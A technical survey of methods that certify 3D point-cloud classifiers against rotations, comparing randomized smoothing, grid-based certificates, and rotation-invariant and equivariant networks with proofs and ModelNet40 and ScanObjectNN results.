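A turn of 10 degrees about the x-axis followed by 10 degrees about the y-axis is equivalent to a single turn of roughly 14.1 degrees about a slanted axis. The order also matters. A quarter turn about the z-axis moves the point (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and a quarter turn about the x-axis then moves it to (0, 0, 1). In the opposite order, the x-turn leaves the point in place and the z-turn moves it to (0, 1, 0).

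3DeformRS describes a general rotation by three angles, about x, y and z in that order. It draws each angle uniformly and certifies any attack whose three angles have absolute values that sum to less than λ(pA − pB). On ModelNet40, the average certified radius for this sum was 0.21 radians (12 degrees) for PointNet and 0.34 radians (19 degrees) for CurveNet.

The theorem behind these radii compares two votes on the original cloud, one with random angles centred on zero and one with random angles centred on the attacker's. A deployed classifier instead receives the cloud after the attacker has turned it, and turns it again. If the attacker makes a quarter turn about z and the classifier then makes a quarter turn about x, the point (1, 0, 0) ends up at (0, 0, 1), whereas adding the angles, as the theorem does, puts the x-turn first and sends the point to (0, 1, 0). The multi-axis radii are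 therefore not certificates against general rotations. They do hold against an attacker who turns the object only about the x-axis, because the classifier also turns about x first, so the two x-angles add.

This objection seems to have no published reply. Pérez and colleagues state that certifying the parameters is equivalent to certifying the input, which is true for a single axis. They compared 3DeformRS with 3DCertify only on single-parameter transformations, but the reason they gave was that the two methods measure attack size differently.

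The closest published test is on images, where interpolation makes two successive rotations differ from a single rotation by the combined angle. Fischer and colleagues computed the certified radius anyway for 30 pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset and tried 100 rotations within each radius. For 14 pictures, at least one rotation changed the label. On four other datasets, they found violations for at most one picture in 30. The violations disappeared when they masked the corners of the pictures and replaced each pair of successive rotations with a single exact one.

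The error may be modest for small rotations of a point cloud. Rotating by 0.2 radians about x and then by 0.2 radians about z gives a result that differs from the reverse order by a rotation of about 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. The published radii could therefore be nearly right, but nobody has proved it.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), by Fischer, Baader and Vechev, has the same flaw. It applies the Gaussian radius to all three angles at once and suggests certifying a radius of √3π to cover every rotation. In 3DeformRS, the flaw also affects tapering and general affine maps, whose parameters do not add either.

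### A grid of rotations with noise on the points

Chu and colleagues recognised that general rotations are not additive. They considered working out how an attack changes the distribution of the random rotations, but found the result too complicated to use. Their method for general rotations instead adds Gaussian noise to the point coordinates, so the classifier votes over noisy copies and rotations appear only in the proof.

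The proof starts with a grid of rotations over the range to be certified, such as every turn of up to 15 degrees about any axis. It applies each grid rotation to the cloud and uses Cohen and colleagues' formula to compute a certified radius r for the rotated cloud. The vote must give the same label for all of these clouds. Finally, the proof shows that every other rotation in the range produces a cloud within r of one of the grid clouds.

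For the last step, suppose a rotation differs from its nearest grid rotation by an angle θ′. A point at distance d from the centre then lies at most θ′d from its position in the grid cloud. The Euclidean distance between the two clouds is therefore at most θ′‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the points' squared distances from the centre. The certificate holds if θ′‖x‖ is less than r for every rotation in the range.

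Each cloud fits inside a sphere of radius 1, so ‖x‖ is at most √N, which is 8 for 64 points and 32 for 1,024. A grid of fineness M contains about 4πM³ rotations and, for angles up to R, leaves a gap θ′ of at most about 1.11R/M. An r of 0.1 was certified for 70.8% of 64-point clouds. With that r and R = 15° (0.262 radians), keeping θ′‖x‖ at or below r requires M = 24 for 64 points and M = 94 for 1,024.

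| Points in the cloud | Largest allowed gap θ′ | Rotations in the grid | Network runs, at 10,000 noisy copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.72° | about 170,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 1,024 | 0.18° | about 10 million | 100 billion |

These are worst-case figures, because most points lie well inside the sphere. Chu and colleagues also use a slightly tighter bound on the gap, and a more efficient grid might need about a tenth as many rotations. The grid size would still grow with the 3/2 power of the number of points, so a cloud with sixteen times as many points would need about 60 times as many rotations, unless it also tolerated more noise.

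Chu and colleagues keep the total chance of error at 0.1% by dividing it among the grid rotations. Even with 170,000 grid rotations, the largest radius they can certify with 10,000 copies falls only from about 3.2σ to 2.9σ.

For 64-point ModelNet40 clouds, the certified accuracies were as follows.

| Largest turn, about any axis | Certified accuracy | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 78.5% | 89.4% |
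| 10° | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| 15° | 55.5% | 63.1% |

Rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis include every combination of turns of up to 5 degrees about each of three axes, the hardest rotation test in 3DCertify's main experiments. Chu and colleagues give certified accuracy on that test as 69.2% for TPC and 49.6% for 3DCertify, but the comparison is not exact. They calculated the 49.6% from the published certified ratio, and the share of 3DCertify's own 100 test objects that were certified was nearer 54%. They also trained their own PointNet, with random deformations and a penalty for inconsistent predictions, so some of the improvement may come from the network. They reported no general-rotation results for clouds of more than 64 points, where the computation needed for the grid would matter most.

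### Twisting, shearing, tapering and other linear maps

Twisting turns each point about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height z. The height does not change, so two twists add up, and so do two shears. TPC certifies both with a single vote, as it does for z-rotations. Tapering multiplies a point's horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz. Two tapers multiply them by

(1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z) = 1 + (θ₁ + θ₂)z + θ₁θ₂z²

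and the z² term means that the result is not a taper. TPC therefore uses noise and a grid again. A taper has only one parameter, so the grid is a line of values and its size grows only with √N.

On 64-point clouds, certified accuracy was 83.8% for twists of up to 20 degrees, compared with 20.3% for 3DCertify. Certified accuracy was 64.3% for twists of up to 180 degrees, 77.7% for shears of up to 0.2 and 66.0% for tapers of up to 0.5. With CurveNet, it rose to 86.2% for twists of up to 180 degrees.

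TPC can also certify against every small linear map, which multiplies each point by I + A, where I is the identity matrix and A is any 3×3 matrix of limited size. Chu and colleagues measure the size of A by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Applying two such maps in turn does not simply add their A matrices, but the error is simple enough that they can correct the certified radius for it. Certified accuracy was 74.0% for norms of up to 0.1 and 59.9% for norms of up to 0.2.

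A rotation by θ has norm 2√2 sin(θ/2), so these limits include every rotation of up to 4.0 and 8.1 degrees respectively, about any axis. This certificate needs no grid and, unlike the grid method, does not need more computation for larger clouds. It may be the better choice for very small rotations, since the grid method certified 78.5% at 5 degrees with far more computation. It also covers some stretching and squeezing, which the stronger of Zhao and colleagues' attacks uses.

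### Voting over all of SO(3)

The wrap-around that makes a full-circle vote independent of the starting angle has a counterpart in three dimensions. Suppose the classifier draws a rotation R uniformly from SO(3), applies it to the cloud x, and returns the label that the base classifier f gives most often. If an attacker first applies a rotation S, the copies are RSx instead of Rx. The uniform distribution on SO(3), called the Haar measure, has a property that Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, use to define it: multiplying every rotation in a set by the same fixed rotation leaves the probability of the set unchanged. So RS has the same distribution as R, and for every label c

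P(f(RSx) = c) = P(f(Rx) = c)

Rotating the input does not change the vote shares, so the ideal smoothed classifier is exactly rotation-invariant, however badly the base classifier performs in particular poses. Certifying this invariance requires no vote margin. *On the Universality of Rotation Equivariant Point Cloud Networks* (2020) uses the same kind of averaging in a proof about networks whose outputs rotate with their inputs.

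Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) call full averaging over a set of symmetries "theoretically sound but intractable for all but very small groups" in *When and How to Canonize*. Voting is easier because it just has to identify the leading label, which random samples can do. The only remaining error comes from sampling. If the top label leads the runner-up by 20 percentage points, about 350 random rotations keep the chance of the runner-up coming out ahead below 0.1%. A lead of 2 points requires about 35,000. When the two leading labels are nearly tied, a careful implementation would abstain.

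The rotations must be uniform on SO(3), and rotating by uniform random angles about the x-, y- and z-axes does not achieve this. It tips the object's own x-axis to within 30 degrees of vertical in a third of all copies, compared with 13% for uniform rotations, so the vote would depend on the object's starting pose. *Heat Field Signatures* (2026) gives a correct method, which fills a 3×3 matrix with independent standard normal numbers and factors it into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 and an upper triangular matrix (the QR decomposition). The method then negates each column of the first matrix whose corresponding diagonal entry in the triangular matrix is negative. If the resulting determinant is −1, it negates one column.

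Neither TPC nor 3DeformRS tests this classifier, but earlier results show roughly what to expect. PointNet scored 83.6% on ModelNet40 when trained and tested on freely rotated objects. An object labelled correctly in at most half of its poses has an average accuracy of at most 50%, so at least 67% of the objects must be labelled correctly in more than half of their poses. A vote over SO(3) would give those objects the right label in every pose. The true share is probably higher. By comparison, TPC certified 55.5% for turns of only 15 degrees, although on 64-point clouds. The base classifier must train on free rotations, because most votes of a PointNet trained only on upright objects would be wrong.

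### Compared with bound propagation

Voting takes much less computation when a single vote is enough. Pérez and colleagues certified a 64-point PointNet against z-rotations in about 40 seconds for each value of λ, while 3DCertify on the same processor took about 13,000 seconds for 1 degree and 89,000 seconds for 10 degrees. They tried up to 18 values, for a total of about 12 minutes. For all of SO(3), a vote of a few thousand network runs would replace the 2.9 million proofs that 3DCertify would need. TPC is the exception because its grid requires up to billions of network runs per object. Chu and colleagues report 9.56 milliseconds per cloud for rotations of up to 15 degrees, but this is almost certainly the time to make a prediction, not to check the grid.

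3DCertify and smoothing certify different models. 3DCertify certifies the network itself, which still needs only one run per prediction. A smoothed classifier runs the network hundreds or thousands of times per prediction, and its certificate does not apply to the network inside it. Suppose the network mislabels a chair only when it is rotated between 17.2 and 17.4 degrees from its usual position. 3DCertify could not certify any range containing those angles, because the network is wrong there. The vote would barely change, because so few of the rotated copies fall between those angles. The smoothed classifier is therefore the better one to deploy if the extra runs are acceptable.

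Voting also gives a weaker guarantee than 3DCertify's deterministic method. At 99.9% confidence, 10,000 objects certified by voting could include about ten false certificates, whereas 3DCertify would produce none. A voting certificate covers the label that infinitely many random copies would choose, but the deployed program draws a finite number of new copies for each cloud, so it can occasionally return a different label or abstain even when the certificate is valid.

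## Rotation-invariant networks built from distances, angles and local frames

Voting over all of SO(3) gives a rotation-invariant label but takes hundreds or thousands of network runs per object. A network needs only one run if its inputs are distances and angles measured on the object instead of coordinates, because these do not change when the object rotates. The original and rotated clouds therefore get the same label. This certifies the label for every rotation, however close the two leading scores are, without random samples or bounds on the layers. In exact arithmetic, the certified accuracy over SO(3) equals the ordinary test accuracy.

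### Why distances and angles do not change

A rotation is a 3×3 matrix R with RᵀR = I. The proof takes two lines, for any two vectors u and v:

(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv = u · v

‖u‖ = √(u · u) and ∠(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)), so lengths and angles also stay the same.

Here the vectors are either differences between points or surface normals, which are unit vectors that are perpendicular to the surface and turn with the object. Each point also keeps the same nearest neighbours when the object rotates, because finding them requires only distances.

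The point pair feature describes two points and their normals with three angles and a distance. Deng, Birdal and Ilic (2018), in *PPF-FoldNet*, used it to match patches of indoor scans. For points p₁ and p₂ with normals n₁ and n₂, let d = p₁ − p₂. The feature is

( ∠(n₁, d), ∠(n₂, d), ∠(n₁, n₂), ‖d‖ )

Suppose p₁ lies on the side of a tin and p₂ on the edge of its lid. A 90° rotation about the vertical axis maps (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z).

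| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| n₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| p₂ | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| n₂ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| d | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| ∠(n₁, d) | 54.7° | 54.7° |
| ∠(n₂, d) | 125.3° | 125.3° |
| ∠(n₁, n₂) | 90° | 90° |
| ‖d‖ | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Deng and colleagues proved that the four numbers determine the pair up to a rotation about the first normal and a reflection. A network that describes a neighbourhood by pairing its centre with each neighbour can therefore give different neighbourhoods the same features. On a flat patch, every neighbour at distance 1 has the feature (90°, 90°, 0°, 1), whether the neighbours surround the centre or all lie on one side of it.

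### Local reference frames

A local reference frame fills this gap by giving each neighbourhood its own coordinate axes, which turn with the object. The usual way to find them is from the spread of the neighbours. Zhang, Hua and Yeung (2022), in *RIConv++*, start from the matrix

C = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − p)(xᵢ − p)ᵀ

where p is the centre, the xᵢ are its neighbours, and the weight wᵢ falls from its largest value near p to zero at the farthest neighbour. The eigenvectors of C are three perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues measure how widely the neighbours spread along each. On a nearly flat patch, the direction of least spread is close to the surface normal, so it can replace the normal when a cloud has none. Rotating the object changes C to RCRᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the old ones rotated by R.

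If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the three axes, a neighbour x has the local coordinates

( e₁ · (x − p), e₂ · (x − p), e₃ · (x − p) )

Each coordinate is an inner product of two vectors that rotate together, so the proof above applies. The coordinates jointly give the neighbour's full position, which a point pair feature does not.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, since e and −e are equally valid. *RI-Mamba* (2026), which describes a network for finding shapes from text, takes the direction in which most points lie as positive. Zhang and colleagues found the two axes along the surface unreliable and kept only the axis of least spread. On six scanned models with added noise, this single axis was more repeatable than a full frame. Wang and Gao (2026), in *SHReg*, still describe local frames as fragile.

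### RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv

These three networks pick centre points spread over the object and find each centre's nearest neighbours. They describe each neighbour by a few invariant numbers, which a small shared network turns into features. Max pooling combines the features, and the next layer repeats the process with fewer centres.

*Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) presents RIConv, which describes a neighbour by its distances to the centre p and to the neighbourhood's average position m, and by two angles relative to the line from p to m. The network also cuts the neighbourhood into slices along this line, which gives the features an order. RIConv scored 86.4% on ModelNet40 under z/SO(3). With raw coordinates in place of the distances and angles, the same design reached 91.8% but was no longer robust to free rotation.

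RIConv++ describes each neighbour with eight numbers. Four form a point pair feature between the neighbour and the centre, with local axes in place of normals and a sign on one angle. The other four are the angle, seen from the centre, between the neighbour and the next one clockwise around the centre's axis, and the three angles of the point pair feature between those two neighbours. These four describe how the neighbours are arranged, and they raised accuracy from 88.4% to 91.2%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the coordinates in DGCNN with the eight numbers, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.2% under z/z but rose from 20.6% to 90.2% under z/SO(3).

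*RISurConv* (Zhang, Yang and Xiang, 2024) describes each neighbour of a point with fourteen numbers. The neighbour, the centre and the two adjacent neighbours form two triangles with a common edge. One length and five angles describe the triangles and the fold between them, and eight more angles relate the four normals to the edges. The network also has attention layers, which let each feature draw on the others. The fourteen numbers do not quite determine the triangles and normals, although Zhang and colleagues argue that they do. Reflecting the normal at one outer corner through the plane of its triangle preserves the normal's angles with the triangle's edges, so all fourteen numbers stay the same. The network therefore cannot distinguish the two arrangements, though the certificate still holds.

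The table gives accuracy under z/SO(3) for 1,024-point clouds without supplied normals. Many objects in the hardest version of ScanObjectNN are badly cropped.

| Network | Numbers per neighbour | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIConv | 4 | 86.4% | 68.3% |
| RIConv++ | 8 | 91.2% | 80.3% |
| RISurConv | 14 | 95.6% | 93.1% |

With supplied normals, RIConv++ scored 91.3% and RISurConv 96.0% on ModelNet40. Except where the invariance is inexact, as described below, these accuracies are certified for every rotation. Even RIConv trained on 128-point clouds reached 76.0%, well above TPC's certified accuracy on 64-point clouds for rotations of up to 15 degrees. RIConv++ is also fast, classifying a batch of 16 objects in 0.029 seconds.

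RISurConv's large lead needs independent confirmation. Most of its gain over RIConv++ came from its attention layers, since it scored 92.8% without them and its features raised DGCNN only to 92.0%. When *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* trained both networks with the same shorter recipe on ten ModelNet40 categories, RISurConv averaged 89.6% and RIConv++ 91.6%.

### What invariant features leave out

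A reflection matrix Q also satisfies QᵀQ = I, so the two-line proof applies to mirror images as well. A network that receives only distances and unsigned angles must therefore give a left glove and a right glove the same label. This matters more for molecules than for furniture. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) notes that molecule generators built on distances and angles produce the two mirror-image forms at random.

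Mirror images can be told apart with a quantity that changes sign under reflection but not under rotation, such as the signed volume u · (v × w). For unit vectors along the x-, y- and z-axes it equals 1, and reversing the z-axis makes it −1. *Polyatomic Complexes* (2024), also about atoms, proves that all pairwise distances together with signed volumes determine an arrangement up to rotation and translation. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses a directed distance that also changes sign under reflection but not under rotation. RIConv++ can in principle tell mirror images apart because it sorts neighbours clockwise around an axis, and a reflection reverses that order. This works only where the axis has a reliable sign.

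Local features also lose the relative pose of distant parts. *The Devil is in the Pose* (2022) illustrates this with a face. Turning the mouth upside down changes a smile into a frown, but every distance and angle within the mouth stays the same. A network that describes each part separately and then pools the results gives both faces the same output. *Polyatomic Complexes* cites a stronger result, that descriptors combining only a few neighbouring atoms at a time give identical values for families of different arrangements.

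Relative pose can itself be written in invariant numbers. Let the rows of F₁ and F₂ be the axes of two local frames. Rotating the object turns them into F₁Rᵀ and F₂Rᵀ, so

(F₁Rᵀ)(F₂Rᵀ)ᵀ = F₁RᵀRF₂ᵀ = F₁F₂ᵀ

and the nine entries of F₁F₂ᵀ, which give the orientation of one patch relative to the other, stay the same. *PaRot* (2023) feeds its network the differences in position and orientation between patches. The network in *The Devil is in the Pose* uses an extended point pair feature to adjust its weights to each neighbour's relative pose. *Local-consistent Transformation Learning for Rotation-invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2024) makes the frames of nearby patches agree, then recovers the remaining pose with a rotation-equivariant network. *HFBRI-MAE* (2025) adds three distances and two angles measured over a wider region. RIConv++ has a simpler solution: its last layer treats all 128 remaining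 centres as one neighbourhood.

### Where exactness breaks

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and that every choice the program makes depends only on inner products. Symmetric neighbourhoods can violate the second assumption. Suppose a centre has six neighbours, one at distance 1 in each direction along the x-, y- and z-axes. With equal weights, C is twice the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector. A typical eigenvector routine then returns the coordinate axes, both before and after the object turns by 30°. The frame has not turned with the object, so the local coordinates change. The RIConv++ weights fail differently here, because neighbours at equal distances make the weight formula 0/0.

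When neighbours lie nearly on a line, as on a chair leg or lamp pole, they spread about equally little in all directions perpendicular to it, so moving one point slightly can swing the axis of least spread by up to 90°. The reference line in RIConv has no direction when the centre coincides with the average position of its neighbours. The network then uses the line to the farthest neighbour, so the reference line can jump, and if two neighbours are equally far, the choice between them is arbitrary.

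The majority rule that sets an axis's sign is unreliable on flat patches, such as a tabletop. All the points project to zero on the axis perpendicular to the patch, so rounding errors determine its sign. Flipping the axis changes the angles measured from it, for example from 45° to 135°.

When a program rotates a recorded cloud, normals estimated from its noisy points rotate with it, so the proof still holds. But when the real object turns in front of a sensor, the sensor records new points, with new noise and from other sides of the object. The estimated normals then change by more than the rotation, and the certificate does not apply. All three networks are also unusually sensitive to noise in the point positions.

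Farthest point sampling, which all three networks use to pick centres, repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. It depends only on distances, but many implementations start from a random point, so two runs on the same cloud can give different labels. Starting from the first point in the list removes the randomness but makes the label depend on the order of the points. Starting from the point farthest from the cloud's average position avoids both problems, unless two points are equally far.

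Ties among nearest neighbours cause a similar problem. If a layer takes eight neighbours and the eighth and ninth are equally distant, rounding may cause it to select one before the rotation and the other after it. Exact ties are rare among points sampled at random from a surface but common on regular grids.

Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so rounding alone usually matters only when the two leading scores are almost equal. Angles between nearly parallel vectors are more sensitive because the arccosine is very steep there, and an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the cosine becomes 0.02° in the angle. The greater danger is that a tiny error changes a discrete choice, such as the sign of an axis or which points are neighbours, and so changes the features substantially.

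These failures are visible in the results of *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, which rotated the same 300 test objects in 10-degree steps about four kinds of axis. The accuracy of RIConv ranged from 89.3% to 92.7%. RIConv++ ranged from 90.7% to 94.7%, so at least 12 objects changed between right and wrong labels. An exactly invariant network would have scored the same at every angle, as two rotation-equivariant networks in the same test did, although the paper treats the narrow ranges as confirmation of exact invariance. The certified accuracies in the table above therefore apply to the mathematical design, and a running program may score a few points lower.

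A strict certificate for the program would require fixing the starting point of the sampling, then checking for each cloud that the gaps between eigenvalues, between neighbour distances and between the two sides of each sign vote all exceed the largest possible rounding error. Clouds that fail this check could be handled by a vote over random rotations.

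## Rotation-equivariant networks

Describing an object by distances and angles removes the rotation at the first step but loses some information, such as how distant parts are oriented relative to each other. A rotation-equivariant network keeps directions as features. The features in every layer rotate with the input, and only the last step removes the rotation. In exact arithmetic, this again certifies the label for all rotations in SO(3).

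Write a cloud as a matrix X with one point per row, so that multiplying by a rotation matrix R on the right turns every point. *VN-Transformer* (2022) uses this notation to define the two properties for a function f:

- f is rotation-equivariant if f(XR) = f(X)R for every R
- f is rotation-invariant if f(XR) = f(X) for every R

If f and g are equivariant, then g(f(XR)) = g(f(X)R) = g(f(X))R, so applying one after the other is equivariant too. A whole network can therefore be proved equivariant by checking one layer at a time.

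### Vector Neurons

An ordinary network stores a feature as a list of C numbers, with no rule for how they should change when the object rotates. *Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021) replaces each number with a 3D vector, so a feature becomes a matrix V with C rows and three columns. Rotating the object by a matrix R changes V to VR.

A linear layer multiplies V on the left by a matrix of learned weights W. Because W(VR) = (WV)R for any rotation R, rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. The weights mix whole vectors, while the rotation mixes the three coordinates inside each vector. The layer cannot add a constant, as ordinary layers do, because a constant vector would not rotate with the object. Subtracting the cloud's average position beforehand keeps shifts of the whole cloud from affecting the network's output.

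An ordinary ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, so its effect depends on where the coordinate axes point. The vector version computes its own direction from the data. It forms two vectors, q = WV and k = UV, where W and U are learned rows of C weights, and outputs

v′ = q if q · k ≥ 0, and otherwise v′ = q − (q · k) k / ‖k‖²

The second case removes the component of q that points opposite to k. Since (qR) · (kR) = q · k, the same case applies before and after a rotation, and v′ rotates with the object.

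Averaging vectors over the points is also equivariant. Litany and colleagues define a counterpart to max pooling that computes a learned direction for each vector and keeps the vector with the largest inner product with its own direction. Averaging scored slightly higher in most of their comparisons, so they used it in the main experiments.

The last step multiplies V by the transpose of another equivariant matrix T:

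(VR)(TR)ᵀ = VRRᵀTᵀ = VTᵀ

Each entry of VTᵀ is an inner product of two vectors that rotate together, so the rotation cancels. Choosing T = V would give C² numbers. Litany and colleagues instead use a small equivariant network to produce a T with three rows, which gives 3C numbers. An ordinary classification head then converts these into scores.

For example, take two vector features v₁ and v₂, with W = (4, 1) and U = (−2, 1), and rotate the object 90° about the vertical axis.

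| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| v₂ | (0, 2, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) |
| q = 4v₁ + v₂ | (4, 2, 0) | (−2, 4, 0) |
| k = −2v₁ + v₂ | (−2, 2, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) |
| q · k | −4 | −4 |
| v′ = q + ½k | (3, 3, 0) | (−3, 3, 0) |
| v′ · v₁ | 3 | 3 |
| v′ · v₂ | 6 | 6 |

The output v′ turns by 90° and the two inner products stay the same. An ordinary ReLU would leave q unchanged before the turn, but after the turn it would shorten (−2, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0).

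Litany and colleagues built vector versions of PointNet and DGCNN. PointNet needed an extra first layer that combines each point with its neighbours, because linear layers can only turn a single input vector into multiples of itself. The table gives the ModelNet40 accuracy they reported.

| Network | z/z | z/SO(3) | SO(3)/SO(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 19.6% | 74.7% |
| VN-PointNet | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
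| DGCNN | 90.3% | 33.8% | 88.6% |
| VN-DGCNN | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% |

Exact invariance lowers accuracy on upright objects by less than one percentage point for DGCNN and by more than eight for PointNet. The vector version of DGCNN has a certified accuracy of 89.5% over all of SO(3), a little below the 91.2% that RIConv++ reached with distances and angles. A vector layer also has only about 2/9 as many weights as an ordinary one, because it replaces N numbers with N/3 vectors and uses two weight matrices, for q and k.

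Reflections also satisfy RRᵀ = I, so Vector Neurons, like distances and unsigned angles, cannot tell mirror images apart.

### Features of higher degree

Vectors are one kind of feature that changes predictably under rotation. Thomas, Kearnes and colleagues (2018), in *Tensor field networks*, use a whole family, indexed by a degree ℓ. A feature of degree ℓ is a list of 2ℓ + 1 numbers, which a rotation mixes together using a fixed matrix of that size. Degree 0 is a single number that never changes, such as a distance. Degree 1 is an ordinary vector. Degree 2 has five numbers and can describe how widely a patch of points spreads in different directions. (The symmetric matrix C behind a local reference frame has six separate entries, which split into one number of degree 0 and five of degree 2.)

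Spherical harmonics are functions that map a direction to a feature of a given degree. Degree 0 gives a constant, degree 1 gives the direction itself, and degree 2 gives five quadratic expressions such as xy and x² − y².

To combine two features, the network multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. It then sorts the products into new features using fixed numbers called Clebsch-Gordan coefficients. Two vectors give nine products, which form:

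- their dot product, of degree 0
- their cross product, of degree 1
- five remaining numbers, of degree 2

In general, degrees k and ℓ combine into every degree from |k − ℓ| to k + ℓ.

For each point, a Tensor Field Network layer combines every neighbour's feature with the spherical harmonics of the direction to that neighbour, scales the result by a learned function of the distance, and sums over the neighbours. Only the distance functions are learned. The dependence on direction is fixed, which limits what each filter can detect. *SE(3)-Transformers* (Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) loosens this limit by giving each neighbour a weight computed from inner products of features. (SE(3) is the set of all rotations combined with shifts.) The weights are invariant, so the layer remains equivariant.

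Cross products let these networks tell mirror images apart. Thomas and colleagues trained a small network on eight shapes made of blocks, each in a single orientation, including two that were mirror images of each other. The network then classified all eight correctly after random rotations and shifts.

Networks built on spherical harmonics need a lot of computation because they do many multiplications. With degrees 0 to L, one channel holds (L + 1)² numbers, so the matrix that carries a neighbour's feature to a point has (L + 1)⁴ entries: 16 for L = 1, 81 for L = 2 and 256 for L = 3. The network must build this matrix for every pair of neighbouring points because it depends on their relative position, whereas a Vector Neurons layer uses the same weights everywhere. Fuchs and colleagues made one network about 22 times faster by writing a faster program for spherical harmonics, but they still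 used at most 200 points per object on ScanObjectNN.

Thomas and colleagues call their ModelNet40 accuracy decent but give no figure, and Fuchs and colleagues tested on ScanObjectNN instead. Later papers report widely different accuracies for Tensor Field Networks. Litany and colleagues list one at 88.5% under z/z and 85.3% under z/SO(3), and the drop suggests that the tested version was not exactly invariant. In *E2PN* (2022), a Tensor Field Network trained on upright objects scored 62.3% in every pose. It had only 60,000 weights, compared with 1.8 million for DGCNN, which may explain much of the difference.

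### Exact only for a finite set of rotations

*Equivariant Point Network for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids spherical harmonics by using a finite set of rotations. Its network, EPN, stores one feature per point for each of the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 faces, onto itself. Turning the cloud by one of these rotations only reorders the stored features, so pooling over them gives an invariant result.

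The icosahedron has 60 rotational symmetries. The smallest turn among them is 72°, and some rotations are 44° from the nearest of the 60. The tetrahedron gives a coarser set of 12 rotations, and the cube and the octahedron share a set of 24.

*E2PN* describes a more efficient version that stores features for the 12 corners of the icosahedron instead of the 60 rotations. Its experiments show how much the gaps matter. All the networks below were trained on unrotated ModelNet40 objects.

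| Network | Test objects upright | Turned by one of the 60 rotations | Turned by any rotation | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | 92.2% | not reported | 17.3% | 2.0 GB |
| EPN | 91.6% | 91.6% | 32.3% | 13.4 GB |
| E2PN | 91.8% | 91.8% | 42.8% | 4.0 GB |
| Tensor Field Network | 62.3% | not reported | 62.3% | 16.0 GB |
| SE(3)-Transformer | 50.5% | not reported | 50.5% | 19.4 GB |

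Chen and colleagues call the finite set of 60 rotations a good approximation and say that training on rotated objects can reduce its error. Such training raised accuracy on freely rotated objects to 87.8% for EPN and 88.6% for E2PN, but these figures are averages over random poses. The symmetry itself certifies only the 60 rotations, which do not include small ones such as a one-degree turn.

The finite symmetry could still help a verifier. Any rotation is one of the 60 symmetry rotations combined with a smaller one, so bound propagation would need to cover only one sixtieth of SO(3). That would cut the 2.9 million pieces needed for a PointNet to about 49,000. However, EPN's layers are more complicated than PointNet's, and nobody seems to have tried this.

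### Measuring the error

Fuchs and colleagues check exactness by comparing two results: rotating the input and then running the network, and running the network and then rotating its output. The equivariance error is the difference relative to the size of the output, averaged over random rotations:

Δ = ‖f(X)R − f(XR)‖ / ‖f(X)R‖

On a task of predicting the future positions of five charged particles, Δ was 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the SE(3)-Transformer and 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for a Tensor Field Network. These values are close to the limit of single-precision arithmetic. For an attention network without built-in equivariance, Δ was 0.167. An average over random rotations can reveal a programming mistake but cannot bound the error for the worst rotation.

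A classifier's accuracy can also reveal errors in its invariance. An exactly invariant program would score the same under z/z and z/SO(3), but for some of the variants that Litany and colleagues tested, the two scores differ by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which is a few of the 2,468 test objects. The cause may be rounding that changes a discrete choice. The vector ReLU is less sensitive to rounding because both of its cases give q when q · k = 0, so a tiny error at the boundary has a tiny effect. The exception is when k is nearly zero and its direction is unreliable.

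In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, the final features of VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN changed by less than 10⁻⁴ on all five datasets as the rotation grew from 80° to 120°. These Vector Neurons networks therefore avoid most of the problems that unstable local frames cause in RIConv++. A strict certificate for the networks as implemented would still need a bound on the rounding error that is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores.

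### Cheaper networks for continuous rotations

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly made it more efficient to cover every rotation. *Learning Coordinate-based Convolutional Kernels* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ECKConv, which describes a neighbour by three numbers: the angle between the two points' normals, the neighbour's distance along the centre point's normal, and its distance from the line through that normal. Rotations and shifts do not change these numbers, so ECKConv does not need a finite set of rotations.

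Trained on upright ModelNet40 objects, ECKConv scored 90.5% on both upright and arbitrarily rotated objects, or 91.4% when given surface normals. Vector Neurons also scored 90.5% in both tests. ECKConv classified 15.1 batches of 12 objects per second using 1.3 GB of memory, while Vector Neurons classified 8.7 using 2.0 GB. But ECKConv has 27.7 million weights, almost ten times as many as Vector Neurons.

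*Efficient Continuous Group Convolutions for Local SE(3) Equivariance in 3D Point Clouds* (2025) presents a layer that draws one or two local frames at random for each point instead of covering all rotations. The frames rotate with the object, but a new draw can change the output, so any exact guarantee applies to the distribution of outputs, not to a single run.

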